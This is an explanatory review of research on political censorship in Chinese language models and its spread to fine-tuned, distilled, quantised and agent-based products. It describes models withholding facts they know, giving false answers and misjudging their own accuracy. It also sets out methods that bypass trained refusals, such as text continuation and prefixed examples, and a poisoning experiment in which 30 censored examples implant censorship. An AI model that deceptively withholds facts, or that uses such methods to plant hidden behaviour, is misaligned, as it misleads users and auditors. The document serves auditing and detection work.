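The score was zero for 72 of the 646 topics (11.1%), meaning the reasoning contained at least one word from the topic and the answer contained none. This never happened with the 20 comparison topics. Zero scores were most common for questions about the legal system, politics and history, and never occurred for technology or rural issues. An audit that counted only errors and blank replies would have missed these 72 cases.

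But the score is crude. An answer that discussed a topic in other words could score zero, while propaganda that repeated the topic's name could score 100. The comparison is also uneven because it used only 20 ordinary topics, none of them about China.

The researchers then estimated what R1 would have written if its answer had matched its reasoning. They gave the reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built from, and treated V3's reply as the expected answer. Words such as "transparency", "policy" and "fact" often appeared in the expected answers but not in the real ones. Qiu and colleagues interpret this as the removal of factual and critical language.

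Some of the missing words have a simpler explanation. The most common was "review" or "comment", and others included "objective", "suggestion" and "improve". V3 received a long piece of reasoning with no question attached, so it may have reviewed that text as if it were a draft. V3 also refuses some requests itself, so its reply doesn't reliably show what an unfiltered answer would be.

The formula used to compare the expected and actual answers also has a problem. The researchers gave each word a weight of log(*N* / (1 + *n*)), where *N* is the number of texts (2) and *n* is how many of them contain the word. A word that appears in only one text then has a weight of log(2/2) = 0, so the comparison would ignore every omitted word. The formula also gives a negative weight to words in both texts, but the researchers say that none of their weights are negative, so they probably used a different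 version in practice. The count of 72 topics does not depend on this formula and is the study's strongest result.

This method requires visible reasoning, which a company can hide or summarise. It also fails when the reasoning itself is filtered. R1 produced no reasoning when Naseh and colleagues asked about Tiananmen Square. In Qiu and colleagues' test, R1's answers on historical topics closely matched the expected ones even though about a quarter of those topics triggered censorship, perhaps because the reasoning had already drifted from the question.

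### Drawing out facts that a model withholds

Auditors can also look for a filter by changing the conditions until the model gives a different answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) compares several ways of doing this. The paper is mainly about dishonest AI in general, which researchers usually study by training a model to lie. Such a model may be unrealistically easy to catch. Chinese models offered a more natural test because companies had already trained them to withhold facts that they sometimes state correctly.

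The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, the Dalai Lama and the Great Leap Forward. They asked Qwen3-32B all 960 questions five times and kept the 100 with the least accurate answers. They used 10 of these to adjust their methods and 90 for the final test. This procedure favoured questions that Qwen answered falsely over ones it always refused.

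To establish the facts, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 mini each question 20 times. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three answers and another model, Gemini 3 Flash, confirmed it, which left more than 1,500 facts. Gemini then scored the Chinese models' answers from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and checked whether each answer contradicted any of the facts.

The researchers tried several methods:

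- **Text continuation:** present the question as part of a document for the model to continue, without the usual chat format.
- **Earlier examples:** place 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions before the sensitive one.
- **Honesty training:** train the model further on examples of honest behaviour that have nothing to do with China.
- **Honesty instruction:** tell the model in the system prompt to be truthful or neutral.
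- **Writing the user's turn:** have the model continue the user's side of the conversation instead of its own.

The table gives the average honesty score and the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: score | Qwen3-32B: answers with a falsehood | Qwen3-VL-8B: score | Qwen3-VL-8B: answers with a falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
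| Text continuation | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
| Earlier examples | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Honesty training | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Honesty instruction | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Writing the user's turn | 37.9 | 40.6% | 15.5 | 14.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

Honesty training had the largest effect on the smaller model. Over ten answers to each question, the original model stated 26% of the facts correctly more often than it contradicted them. After the training, it did so for 73% of them. The training examples contained none of these facts, so the model must already have learned them. This is stronger evidence of withheld knowledge than Frank's experiments provide, because the gain is large and the researchers measured it on a long list of facts.

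Text continuation and earlier examples, the two most effective methods that need no access to a model's weights, also worked on three much larger models. Text continuation raised DeepSeek-R1-0528's score from 15.3 to 82.6 and Qwen3.5-397B's from 27.1 to 75.6. Earlier examples raised MiniMax-M2.5's score from 26.9 to 74.6.

The methods may work more by disrupting the trained behaviour than by encouraging honesty. Putting examples before the question helped even when they were random chat answers unrelated to truthfulness, and so did further training on ordinary chat instructions. With the examples in place, R1's reasoning often referred to the user's earlier questions as a mix of factual ones. A sensitive question may look less like a political test when it follows 16 ordinary ones.

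None of the methods removed every falsehood. The honesty instruction raised the smaller model's refusals from 17.6% to 35.4%. Having the model write the user's turn had worked in earlier research on models trained to keep secrets, but it lowered both Qwen models' scores. The smaller model produced fewer falsehoods this way mainly because it wrote very little. The researchers also looked for hidden facts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal numbers into more interpretable parts, but found little beyond what was obvious from the text.

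The scores do not measure how honest these models are in general, because the researchers chose questions that Qwen3-32B answered badly. The choice also affects comparisons with other companies' models. A post about the work, also called *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, reports that GLM, MiMo and Kimi scored well without any intervention. These models may be less censored, or they may censor subjects the questions did not cover.

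Text continuation could help auditors find such subjects. When R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 continued the document, they often invented further examples of questions that a censored Chinese chatbot would not answer truthfully. Many resembled the researchers' own questions. An auditor could use these lists to decide what to test next, though a model may be repeating what people have written about Chinese censorship.

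An auditor can try earlier examples on almost any chatbot. Text continuation requires an interface that accepts raw text, and further training requires access to the weights or a training service. If all the methods fail, the auditor can't tell whether the model never learned a fact or is still withholding it.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

Casademunt and colleagues also tested whether a censored model could identify its own falsehoods. They showed each model one of its earlier answers as if another model had written it and asked whether it was accurate. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of the untruthful answers and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the truthful ones. Balanced accuracy, which gives both kinds of answer equal weight, was therefore

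(80.9 + (100 − 8.3)) / 2 = 86.3%.

GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8% on the same answers. The gap was wider for Qwen3-VL-8B, which scored 83.2% on its own answers compared with 96.3% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Asking the models directly whether they had just said anything inaccurate worked less well. Balanced accuracy fell to 75.3% for the larger Qwen and 34.4% for the smaller one, compared with 50% for guessing. The smaller model reported an inaccuracy after 20.5% of its untruthful answers and 51.6% of its truthful ones. A chatbot's assurance that its last answer was accurate is therefore poor evidence.

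The researchers also trained linear probes, the simple classifiers that Frank used, on 306 pairs of examples unrelated to China. In each pair, the model was told to be either truthful or deceptive. The probes scored 71.3% on Qwen3-32B and 82.7% on the smaller model. Running a probe takes less computation than having the model write an assessment, but it requires access to the model's internal numbers.

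All these figures come from the clearer cases, because the researchers left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, such as an answer with a good overall score that contradicted one fact. Reframed answers often mix accurate facts with slanted wording, so they may be harder to detect than the results suggest. An auditor without a list of facts could still use a model's self-assessment to pick out answers for a person to read.

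### Comparing the insides of two models

The methods so far all start from a question or an answer. Model diffing compares the internal numbers of two models, so it can reveal differences that the auditor did not think to ask about. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used it to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. Bricken works at Anthropic, which competes with both companies, and Jiralerspong did the work as an Anthropic Fellow.

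The two models have different designs, so their internal numbers do not correspond directly. A crosscoder solves this by learning one list of features for both models. A feature is a pattern that often stands for something recognisable, such as a subject or a tone. The researchers ran the same web pages and chats through both models and recorded the numbers in their middle layers. The crosscoder learned to rebuild both sets of numbers from a small selection of its 131,072 features.

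In their version, some features belong only to Qwen (*Q*), some only to Llama (*L*), and the rest are shared (*S*). If *f*ᵢ is the strength of feature *i* in a piece of text, and **q**ᵢ and **l**ᵢ are the patterns it stands for in each model, then

Qwen's numbers ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ**q**ᵢ, over the features in *Q* and *S*;

Llama's numbers ≈ Σ *f*ᵢ**l**ᵢ, over the features in *L* and *S*.

Training reduces the errors in both approximations at once. An ordinary crosscoder tends to learn mostly shared features, because each one can reduce both errors. Reserving space for features that can reduce only one model's error makes the crosscoder more likely to find differences between the models.

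A language model then read the passages in which each feature was strongest and wrote a label for the feature. It labeled one of Qwen's features as alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one of Llama's as American exceptionalism, the idea that the United States is uniquely superior. Other Qwen features seemed to represent official positions on Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad.

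A label like this is only a guess, so the researchers tested the features by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It wrote propaganda when they strengthened the party feature and gave a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Strengthening Llama's feature turned a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, while weakening it produced nothing they could interpret.

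The researchers repeated the test on 30 prompts for each feature and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate the answers. Strengthening each feature increased the expected slant in its own model, while a version translated to the other model had almost no effect there. When they asked about other countries, the steered models still brought up the Communist Party or American greatness, so the features do not simply represent propaganda or patriotism in general.

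Steering is good evidence that a feature can cause slanted answers, but it doesn't show how often the feature affects ordinary ones, because the researchers pushed it beyond its normal strength. If a feature belongs only to Qwen, Llama has no closely matching internal pattern, though it may still contain information about the party's positions.

The results vary between training runs. The broad party feature appeared in all five versions of the crosscoder, the American one in four, and the narrower Chinese ones in two or three. Most features assigned to just one model corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers therefore recommend the method as a first screening, followed by steering and other tests.

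They also expected to find political features, because earlier research had described censorship in Chinese models. A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, gave a better example of an unexpected discovery, a feature that makes the OpenAI model refuse requests for copyrighted text. In the same comparison, the researchers found another party feature in the DeepSeek model, but this is not independent confirmation, because DeepSeek made that model by training a version of Qwen3-8B on R1's outputs.

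A crosscoder needs the weights of both models, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model such as GPT-5.5 or Claude. A slant that both models share may also end up among the shared features, where a search for differences would miss it. The method also cannot show whether a feature came from the training text or from a developer's deliberate choice. Comparing a model before and after post-training would help answer that, but in the researchers' early experiments the crosscoder had trouble isolating differences between such closely related models.

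## How a filter passes to fine-tuned and distilled models

Few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most download an open-weight one and fine-tune it. Câmara (2026) argues in *Inherited Weights* that most language models in use outside the United States and China descend from a few pretrained families, including many that their makers advertise as "national" or "sovereign". A fine-tuned model starts with any filter in the original weights, and whether that filter survives depends largely on which subjects the new training examples cover.

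### Why narrow fine-tuning leaves a filter in place

If θ stands for a model's weights and *L*(θ) for its average error on the fine-tuning examples, each small step of training is

θ_new = θ − η∇*L*(θ),

where ∇*L*(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a Qwen model to summarise medical notes. None of its examples mentions Taiwan, so an evasive answer about Taiwan adds nothing to the error, and the training has no direct reason to change it. The answer may still shift, because a model uses the same weights for many subjects, but nothing pushes it towards accuracy.

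Many developers also save money by training only a small addition to the weights. In a common method called low-rank adaptation, the developer freezes a large table of weights *W* and trains two much smaller tables, *B* and *A*, so that the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, *B* has 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows, the addition has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 adjustable numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. The model still uses the original weights, including whatever they contribute to a filter. A small addition can nevertheless change a behaviour a lot if the training examples target it.

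Fine-tuning is also a poor way to add facts. In research Câmara cites, models learned new facts slowly through fine-tuning and made more false claims as they learned them. Câmara founded a Brazilian company that builds its own models and benefits if customers worry about foreign ones, but other people ran these experiments. A slant can also survive later training, as it did in the Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues.

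*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a related test on Qwen2.5. The researchers took the version from before post-training and trained it on harmless text until its internal numbers matched those of the later version. The two versions then matched on every group of subjects except politics that is sensitive in China, where they remained far apart. The same test on Llama 2 showed no such exception. Harmless examples were enough to copy Qwen's general behaviour, but not its behaviour on these subjects. The paper calls that behaviour "deliberately installed", which goes further than the evidence, because a developer's intent cannot be inferred from internal numbers.

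### What distillation copies

In distillation, for a question *x* and a teacher's answer made up of the words *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training the student reduces

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the student gives to each next word. The student improves by finding the teacher's words likely, whether or not they are true. If some of the answers repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan, the student learns to repeat it. If all of them are about algebra, it has no such answer to copy.

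Naseh and colleagues studied both situations. To collect prompts that DeepSeek-R1 censors, they started with 1,965 articles that China Digital Times had saved after they were removed from the Chinese internet. They used these to draw up 96 sensitive categories, then gathered questions from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They dropped any question that any of three other models treated as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that R1 censored. Only 2.7% of R1's replies were open refusals. The other 97.3% were stock answers favourable to China, without the reasoning that R1 normally writes first. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

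DeepSeek had also released six smaller models, made by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples from R1. On the same prompts in English, these models censored only 15 to 30 of their 10,030 answers (0.15% to 0.30%). Most of these answers concerned the 1989 killings. DeepSeek's samples were largely about logic, reasoning and coding, so the smaller models had few political answers to learn from. Naseh and colleagues think it plausible that some censored answers got into the samples anyway.

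Other researchers found much more censorship in the same models. Frank's reviewers labelled 78% of the 7B model's answers as party propaganda, but they tested it in Chinese and included slanted wording that Naseh and colleagues may not have counted as censorship. That model started as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, so its slant may have come from Qwen instead of R1.

The 70B model is a better test of distillation because it started from Meta's Llama. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) had it generate lists of sensitive subjects, then sent six requests about each subject and recorded those on which it refused at least half. It refused requests about subjects such as Taiwan, human rights and the Chinese political system, while the Llama model it came from answered them, so the refusals probably came from R1's outputs. This result is hard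 to reconcile with the 0.15% figure for the same model, though the two teams may have run it differently. DeepSeek's own distilled models therefore show that distillation can greatly weaken a filter, but they don't give a reliable measure of how much.

Naseh and colleagues then deliberately mixed a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan into a set of 1,000 training examples known to improve reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the combined set and tested the model on 200 other questions about Taiwan.

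| Censored examples added to the 1,000 | Answers about Taiwan that were censored |
|---|---|
| 10, chosen at random | 82.0% |
| 10, chosen to cover different aspects of the subject | 84.5% |
| 10, with each answer replaced by the same refusal | 98.5% |
| 30, chosen at random | 95.5% |

Thirty examples make up less than 3% of the mixture. The censorship also spread to other Chinese political subjects, and the model more often skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions. Refusals with identical wording worked best, probably because one fixed sentence is easy to learn.

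A buyer would not have noticed the censorship from tests of ability. The model trained with 30 censored answers scored 43.4% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 41.9% for a model trained on the same data without them. On a mathematics test it scored 81.2%, compared with 84.6%, and on a harder one it solved one more problem out of 30. But the experiment covered only one subject, Taiwan, and the student was a Qwen model, made by Alibaba. That model may already have learned Beijing's position on Taiwan, in which case a few examples would be enough to make it express that position. A model from elsewhere might need more.

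A student model might also pick up a teacher model's trait from data that never mentions it, an effect known as subliminal learning. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company CTGT looked for this effect by training a new model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, which refused sensitive questions or gave answers too favourable to China. CTGT works on high-risk uses of AI, and Semafor presents the research as strengthening the case for American companies to use or distil from Chinese models, so CTGT has a commercial interest in reassuring those companies.

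Chinese models can also inherit traits from American ones. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that many Chinese laboratories at first built on Meta's Llama. Haslett and colleagues offer training on American models' outputs as one possible explanation for the American-looking moral values of Chinese models.

### How many products build on Chinese models

By October 2026, people had downloaded Qwen models more than 3 billion times, and CBS News names Airbnb and Uber among the American companies that use them. Colville and colleagues report that in the first half of 2025, Qwen was the base for 39% of all new fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, a larger share than any other family had. They also report that one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had over 9.5 million downloads in October and November 2025 and served as the base for more than 2,800 others,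 including a Brazilian legal research tool and a chatbot for Ugandan languages.

These figures do not measure how many people use the products. An automated system may download a model thousands of times, while a company with millions of customers needs to download it only once. Many of the derived models are also experiments that nobody uses. Stanford HAI advises governments to base their policies on detailed knowledge of how companies use Chinese models, which download counts cannot provide.

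Price and quality seem to matter more to developers than politics. In a 2025 survey of 292 European users by the research firm Artificial Analysis, which Colville and colleagues cite, 87% were willing to use Chinese models. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that observers of Baidu's Ernie Bot in 2023 expected censorship to hold Chinese models back abroad. For a company that sorts invoices, a filter on Chinese history may never matter. The risk is greater for a company that builds a general chatbot, whose users may not know that the answers come from a filtered model. Qiu and colleagues call this "censorship leakage".

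### Abeja and NurAI

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some of them original Chinese models and others built on Chinese models. They opened a new chat for each question so that earlier answers could not influence later ones, and they kept the randomness settings the same. Where possible, they ran the models themselves or kept to one hosting company. If they doubted that a first answer was typical, they asked the question three times.

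Three attempts are enough to catch common behaviour but often miss rarer behaviour. A model that gives the official line 30% of the time has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of not giving it in any of the three.

The researchers tested a Japanese-language model that Abeja, a listed Japanese company backed by Google and Nvidia, had built on Qwen2.5. Japan's economy ministry has granted Abeja 100 million yen (about $647,000) to develop models. When asked in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations and added the Chinese government's claim that no violations had occurred. In one answer, it described itself as a product of Alibaba Cloud and wrote, "I am inclined to support the official position of the Chinese government."

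The wording of a question also affected the answer. When the researchers used only the Japanese name for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, the model acknowledged Japan's control. When they added the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it answered that the islands had been Chinese territory since ancient times. Abeja's fine-tuning may have changed how the model treats the Japanese name while leaving the older association with the Chinese one. The reference to Alibaba is better evidence of inheritance, because a Japanese company has no reason to train its model to name Alibaba as its maker.

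NurAI is a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia. The Malaysian company Zetrix AI built it on DeepSeek-V3 with help from DeepSeek's staff. When researchers asked it in English about "the history of Taiwan as its own country", they got a balanced answer. When they typed "it's own country" instead, it replied that Taiwan had always been an inalienable part of China. They conclude that a typing error can make a model revert to its original training. This is plausible because developers fine-tune mostly on tidy text, so a slightly unusual question may fall outside what the new training covered.

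The apostrophe may also have had nothing to do with the difference in answers. If NurAI gave the official answer half the time regardless of spelling, one try of each spelling would produce this result one time in four. With three tries of each, getting only balanced answers without the apostrophe and only official answers with it would happen by chance (½)⁶, or 1.6%, of the time. Colville and colleagues do not report how many times they tried each spelling, so the example is a good reason to include typing errors in a test but weak evidence that the apostrophe caused the difference.

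NurAI's answers in Malay mixed Beijing's positions with the religious guidance it was built to offer. It treated support for Taiwan's democracy as contrary to an Islamic perspective "that recognizes the One-China principle". When asked whether Xi Jinping is a dictator, it advised against labelling people hastily. Readers who know Beijing's usual slogans might not recognise its positions when they are presented as religious guidance.

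These answers may not all be inherited. Zetrix runs online government services in Malaysia and has set up an AI centre with a company owned by the government of China's Guangxi region. It may therefore see no reason to remove Beijing's positions, or may prefer to keep them. Some of the slant could also come from NurAI's sources, since its answers on China's human rights record drew on two Indonesian news outlets that have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media.

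Colville and colleagues found similar patterns in models from companies in California and Germany, and none of the ten companies' models was completely free of official Chinese framing. That standard is strict, because a single slanted answer is enough to fail it. The tests are qualitative, with no fixed set of questions and no rates for comparing a derived model with its original. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, which exists to counter foreign influence, paid for the work and had an interest in the subject. Still, the tests show that official Chinese wording can survive in products from other countries.

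### When the adapter adds a filter

An organization that adapts a model can add its own political limits. A university in the United Arab Emirates built a model on Qwen2.5. Its English answers gave the facts about abuses in prisons the country had run in Yemen, but its Arabic answers described the same information as unreliable and repeated the government's denial. In early 2025, Indian companies' models built on DeepSeek refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. Chinese developers have little reason to train a model to protect either government, so these limits were probably added by the organizations that adapted the models.

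These results don't show that the people who adapted the models added the limits on purpose. Waight and colleagues found that models in many languages favour governments that control the press, so ordinary Arabic text could have produced part of the Emirati result. An outright refusal to discuss Modi is harder to explain that way, because web text contains many opinions about him and few refusals. Whatever the cause, an auditor who tests a derived model only on Chinese subjects would miss these limits.

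### Attempts to remove a filter

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 without the Chinese censorship. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model with 40,000 prompts about them in several languages. Unlike narrow fine-tuning on another task, this training dealt directly with the censorship. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 prompts to R1 1776 and found no censored answers.

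R1 1776's answers were not always accurate, though. When the researchers got the original R1 to answer the same prompts, GPT-4.1 judged the original's answer more accurate in 58% of comparisons. That percentage is only a rough guide because the judge was another model. A model can go from withholding facts to inventing them. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly described the activist Qin Yongmin as both a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform.

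Compression can also bring back a filter that retraining had removed. Developers often make a model cheaper to run by quantising it, which means storing each weight less precisely. In a simple version, the software rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 0.01 and retraining has moved a weight from 0.121 to 0.124, both values round to 0.12, so compression erases the change. If enough of the retraining consists of small changes like this, some of the original behaviour may return.

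Rager and colleagues found that refusals returned in an 8-bit version of the smaller, 70B R1 1776. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of China-sensitive topics, none of which the full-precision model refused. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full-precision model described the protests and the crackdown, while the 8-bit version gave R1's old apology. The researchers did not test whether rounding had erased small changes, so that explanation remains a hypothesis.

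A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company had evaluated the full-precision model during development but was running the compressed version in its public service. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Many people compress downloaded models to fit them on their own computers, so a company that removes a filter would need to test the compressed versions too.

Several companies now publish modified Chinese models, and most of them test for themselves how well the changes worked. Interpretic found that 98 of Qwen3.8-27B's 113 answers were censored, and it released an edited version of the model on 31 October 2026. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), by the anoni.net community, reports that Interpretic took the questions from Pan and Xu's list of 145 and found 4 censored answers after the edit.

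Nous Research, which also publishes open models, made Arete-27B from the same Qwen model. According to the company's figures in Webrazzi's *Nous Research'ün Batılı değerlerle yeniden eğittiği Çin merkezli Qwen modeli* (2026), the share of answers that adopted the Chinese government's official line fell from 22% to under 1%.

| Modified model | Original | Before | After | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
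| R1 1776 (Perplexity) | DeepSeek-R1 | All of 10,030 prompts censored | None | Naseh and colleagues |
| Interpretic's edit | Qwen3.8-27B | 98 of 113 answers censored (86.7%) | 4 of 113 (3.5%) | Interpretic |
| Arete-27B (Nous Research) | Qwen3.8-27B | 22% of answers followed the official line | Under 1% | Nous Research |

The two companies reported starting figures of 87% and 22% for the same Qwen model, so such results depend heavily on the questions and on what counts as a failure. R1's figure is 100% because the researchers kept only the prompts that it censored.

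Interpretic's drop from 98 to 4 is too large to be chance, but it is hard to interpret. The company tested the political questions only in Chinese. It describes its method only as a targeted edit of the weights and has not provided a paper or code, so outsiders can't check whether it also used the test questions to decide what to edit, which would inflate the result. Interpretic warns that a substantive answer may still be wrong. As of 1 November, anoni.net had found no independent replication.

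Other companies sell related work. Multiverse Computing's *GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 27B, Now Uncensored* (2026) promotes the company's model optimisation technology, which the company says can remove political restrictions from a model that still refuses harmful requests. Hirundo, which evaluates and repairs models for organisations, has published a modified Qwen programming model. All these companies gain if buyers believe the original models have a serious filter and the modified ones do not.

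Removing refusals is easier than removing slant. Colville and colleagues found official framing in every "uncensored" model they examined, and suggest that developers retrained them too little because of the cost. A developer also has to choose what replaces the official account. Webrazzi described Arete-27B in a headline as retrained with "Western values", so the retraining may have replaced one political outlook with another.

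### Whether companies should have to name the foundation model

A user who wanted to avoid an inherited filter would need to know which model a product was built on. Many Chinese models come with the Apache or MIT licence, which requires anyone who distributes the files to include the licence text. A company that offers only a chatbot distributes no files, so it does not have to tell users which model it uses. Câmara points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 licence also requires anyone who distributes a derived model to put "Llama" at the beginning of its name, but this rule would not make a company name Llama to people who only use its chatbot.

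The European Union's AI Act does not fully close this gap. Its heaviest duties fall on providers, broadly the companies that develop a model or AI system or sell one under their own name. Deployers, which use a system someone else developed, have lighter duties. The Act's transparency rules are mainly meant to ensure that people know when they are dealing with AI. Colville and colleagues object that the rules do not ensure people know which AI it is. They describe a case in which users might never see the name DeepSeek, because a developer outside the EU fine-tunes a DeepSeek model and publishes it under a new name before a European company offers it to the public.

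Colville and colleagues also argue that the Act discourages companies from removing a filter, because a deployer that substantially retrains a model takes on a provider's duties. That seems a minor problem for most companies. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less.

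They propose a law requiring companies to disclose prominently any third-party foundation model in their products. This would take little effort, since a company usually knows which model it downloaded. Buyers could then look up existing tests of that model, and researchers could find other products that might share a newly discovered filter. Disclosure would also give governments information about actual use, which download counts don't provide.

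The main argument against the proposal is that a model's name can mislead customers. Abeja's model and R1 1776 were both built from Chinese models, but they answer questions about China very differently. Customers might reject a carefully retrained model because of its origin and trust an American one that nobody has tested. The name of a model family is also too vague, since DeepSeek's May 2025 update to R1 greatly changed its political answers. A company might reasonably object that its choice of model is a trade secret, or that it switches between several models during a single conversation.

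Distillation makes the disclosure rule harder to write. DeepSeek's 70B distilled model started with the weights of Meta's Llama and was then trained on R1's answers. If a company had to name only the foundation model, it would name Llama, although the refusals that Rager and colleagues found probably came from R1. Requiring companies to name teacher models too would cover this case, but a company may not know where all its training text came from, since the web now contains a great deal of text that other models wrote.

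A regulator would also need a way to check what companies declare. One clue is the tokeniser, the part of a model that divides text into words and pieces of words, called tokens. Fine-tuning normally leaves it unchanged. Câmara counted the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and divided the count in each language by the count in English. For Hindi, the ratio was 5.15 with Qwen 2.5's tokeniser and 2.97 with DeepSeek-V3's. Câmara was comparing prices, but a regulator could use the same counts to test a company's claim about its model. The method would not reveal a distilled model's teacher, because the student keeps its own tokeniser.

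The case for disclosure is stronger if companies have to name the exact model version and any teacher model they knowingly used, because auditors need that information. A public label that gives only a country or model family would be less useful and easier to misread. Neither form of disclosure would replace testing the finished product in the languages its customers use and in the compressed form the company runs.

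## How a filter reaches agents, code and everyday products

Most tests of political filters consist of political questions typed into a chat. But people also use models to write software, sort documents and carry out long tasks, and companies pass the results on to customers who may never see a chatbot. A model can lean more or less in that work than in conversation, so chat tests alone are a poor measure of its bias there.

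### The Vals AI study

Ozerov's October 2026 study for Vals AI covers several of these uses. It tested models from China, the United States, Canada, France, Germany and South Korea on hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. The questions were asked in English, Russian, Spanish, and Chinese in both Simplified and Traditional characters. Scores run from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China), judged from a Western liberal-democratic standpoint, and a mixed answer counts as 0.

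The main chart seems to order models from most to least pro-China, starting with DeepSeek-R1 and ending with Grok 4.7. The first six models are Chinese, but after that models from different countries are mixed. South Korea's Solar Pro 4 comes before China's MiniMax M3, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon comes before MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi. DeepSeek's latest model refused many political questions, while other recent Chinese models rarely refused and more often endorsed the official position.

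Most models, including American ones, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish. The differences between languages were much larger for the Chinese models. Answers in Simplified characters were also slightly more pro-China than answers in Traditional ones. Ozerov first noticed this effect in a multiple-choice test, where it was much stronger, so the answer format affects the results as well as the script.

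Ozerov suspected that models treat the language of a question as a clue to who is asking. A model might answer an English question as if for an American or British reader, and a question in Simplified Chinese as if for someone in Beijing. Results from some models support this idea, since they leaned more towards China when the system prompt placed the company there than when it placed the company in the United States. These clues probably don't explain the whole difference between languages, because the Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues produced a slant through training text alone.

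Some developers have fine-tuned Qwen models to reduce the lean, and Vals AI found lower scores for some of these versions. The original model's positions still appeared at times, as they did in the "uncensored" models that Colville and colleagues examined.

### Chinese models inside an agent harness

Ozerov found that a filter had less effect on political questions when the model ran as an agent. Vals AI ran Chinese models inside two harnesses made for coding agents, Pi and DeepSeek's own, and refusals, endorsements of official positions and the overall lean typically fell. One might expect agents to make a filter worse, since they act on a model's output before anyone reads it.

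The study does not establish why. A harness puts a long set of instructions about files and tools ahead of the user's question, which may disrupt a learned reply. Similarly, Casademunt and colleagues found that Qwen answered more truthfully when they placed 16 unrelated questions and answers before a sensitive question. A coding harness might also lead a model to respond as it would to a software developer who wants a direct answer. Testing with an equally long block of irrelevant text and no tools would help separate these explanations.

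This is good news for companies that build agents on Chinese models, and it is a warning against assuming that a score from a chat test carries over. But Vals AI measured how agents answered political questions, and most agents do other jobs. An agent that prepares a briefing on East Asian trade may run dozens of searches, choose which pages to keep, summarise each one and then combine the summaries. If each of *k* steps has a probability *p* of introducing a slant that later steps keep, the chance that the finished briefing contains at least one is

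1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 2% and *k* = 30, the result is about 45%. The lean per answer could therefore fall while the number of affected documents rose. The calculation assumes that every step touches a sensitive subject and that the steps are independent. An agent that repairs a payroll program would have few such steps or none.

### Yes-or-no answers and routine text

Software often needs an answer it can act on directly, such as yes, no or a category. In Vals AI's tests, forcing a yes or no sometimes changed the results substantially, so a company that needs such answers from a model can't rely on a test of the model's essays.

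Ozerov also tested decision models, which give quick structured outputs for tasks such as classification. Jev and other models of this type assigned high probabilities to some pro-China positions. Suppose a publisher's software uses one to check photo captions and flags any that the model rates as more than 50% likely to be wrong. If a learned bias moves the rating for "Taipei, capital of Taiwan" from 45% to 55%, the software will flag the caption. An editor may not notice the bias because the model gives only a technical-looking number, with no written answer to examine.

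Political bias can also appear in tasks that don't ask about politics. In some routine tasks, models inserted official Chinese terms that imply Taiwan is part of China. For example, a user might ask for a table of regional offices and get one with "Taiwan, China" in the country column. Ozerov worries that such wording enters people's work when nobody reviews the output.

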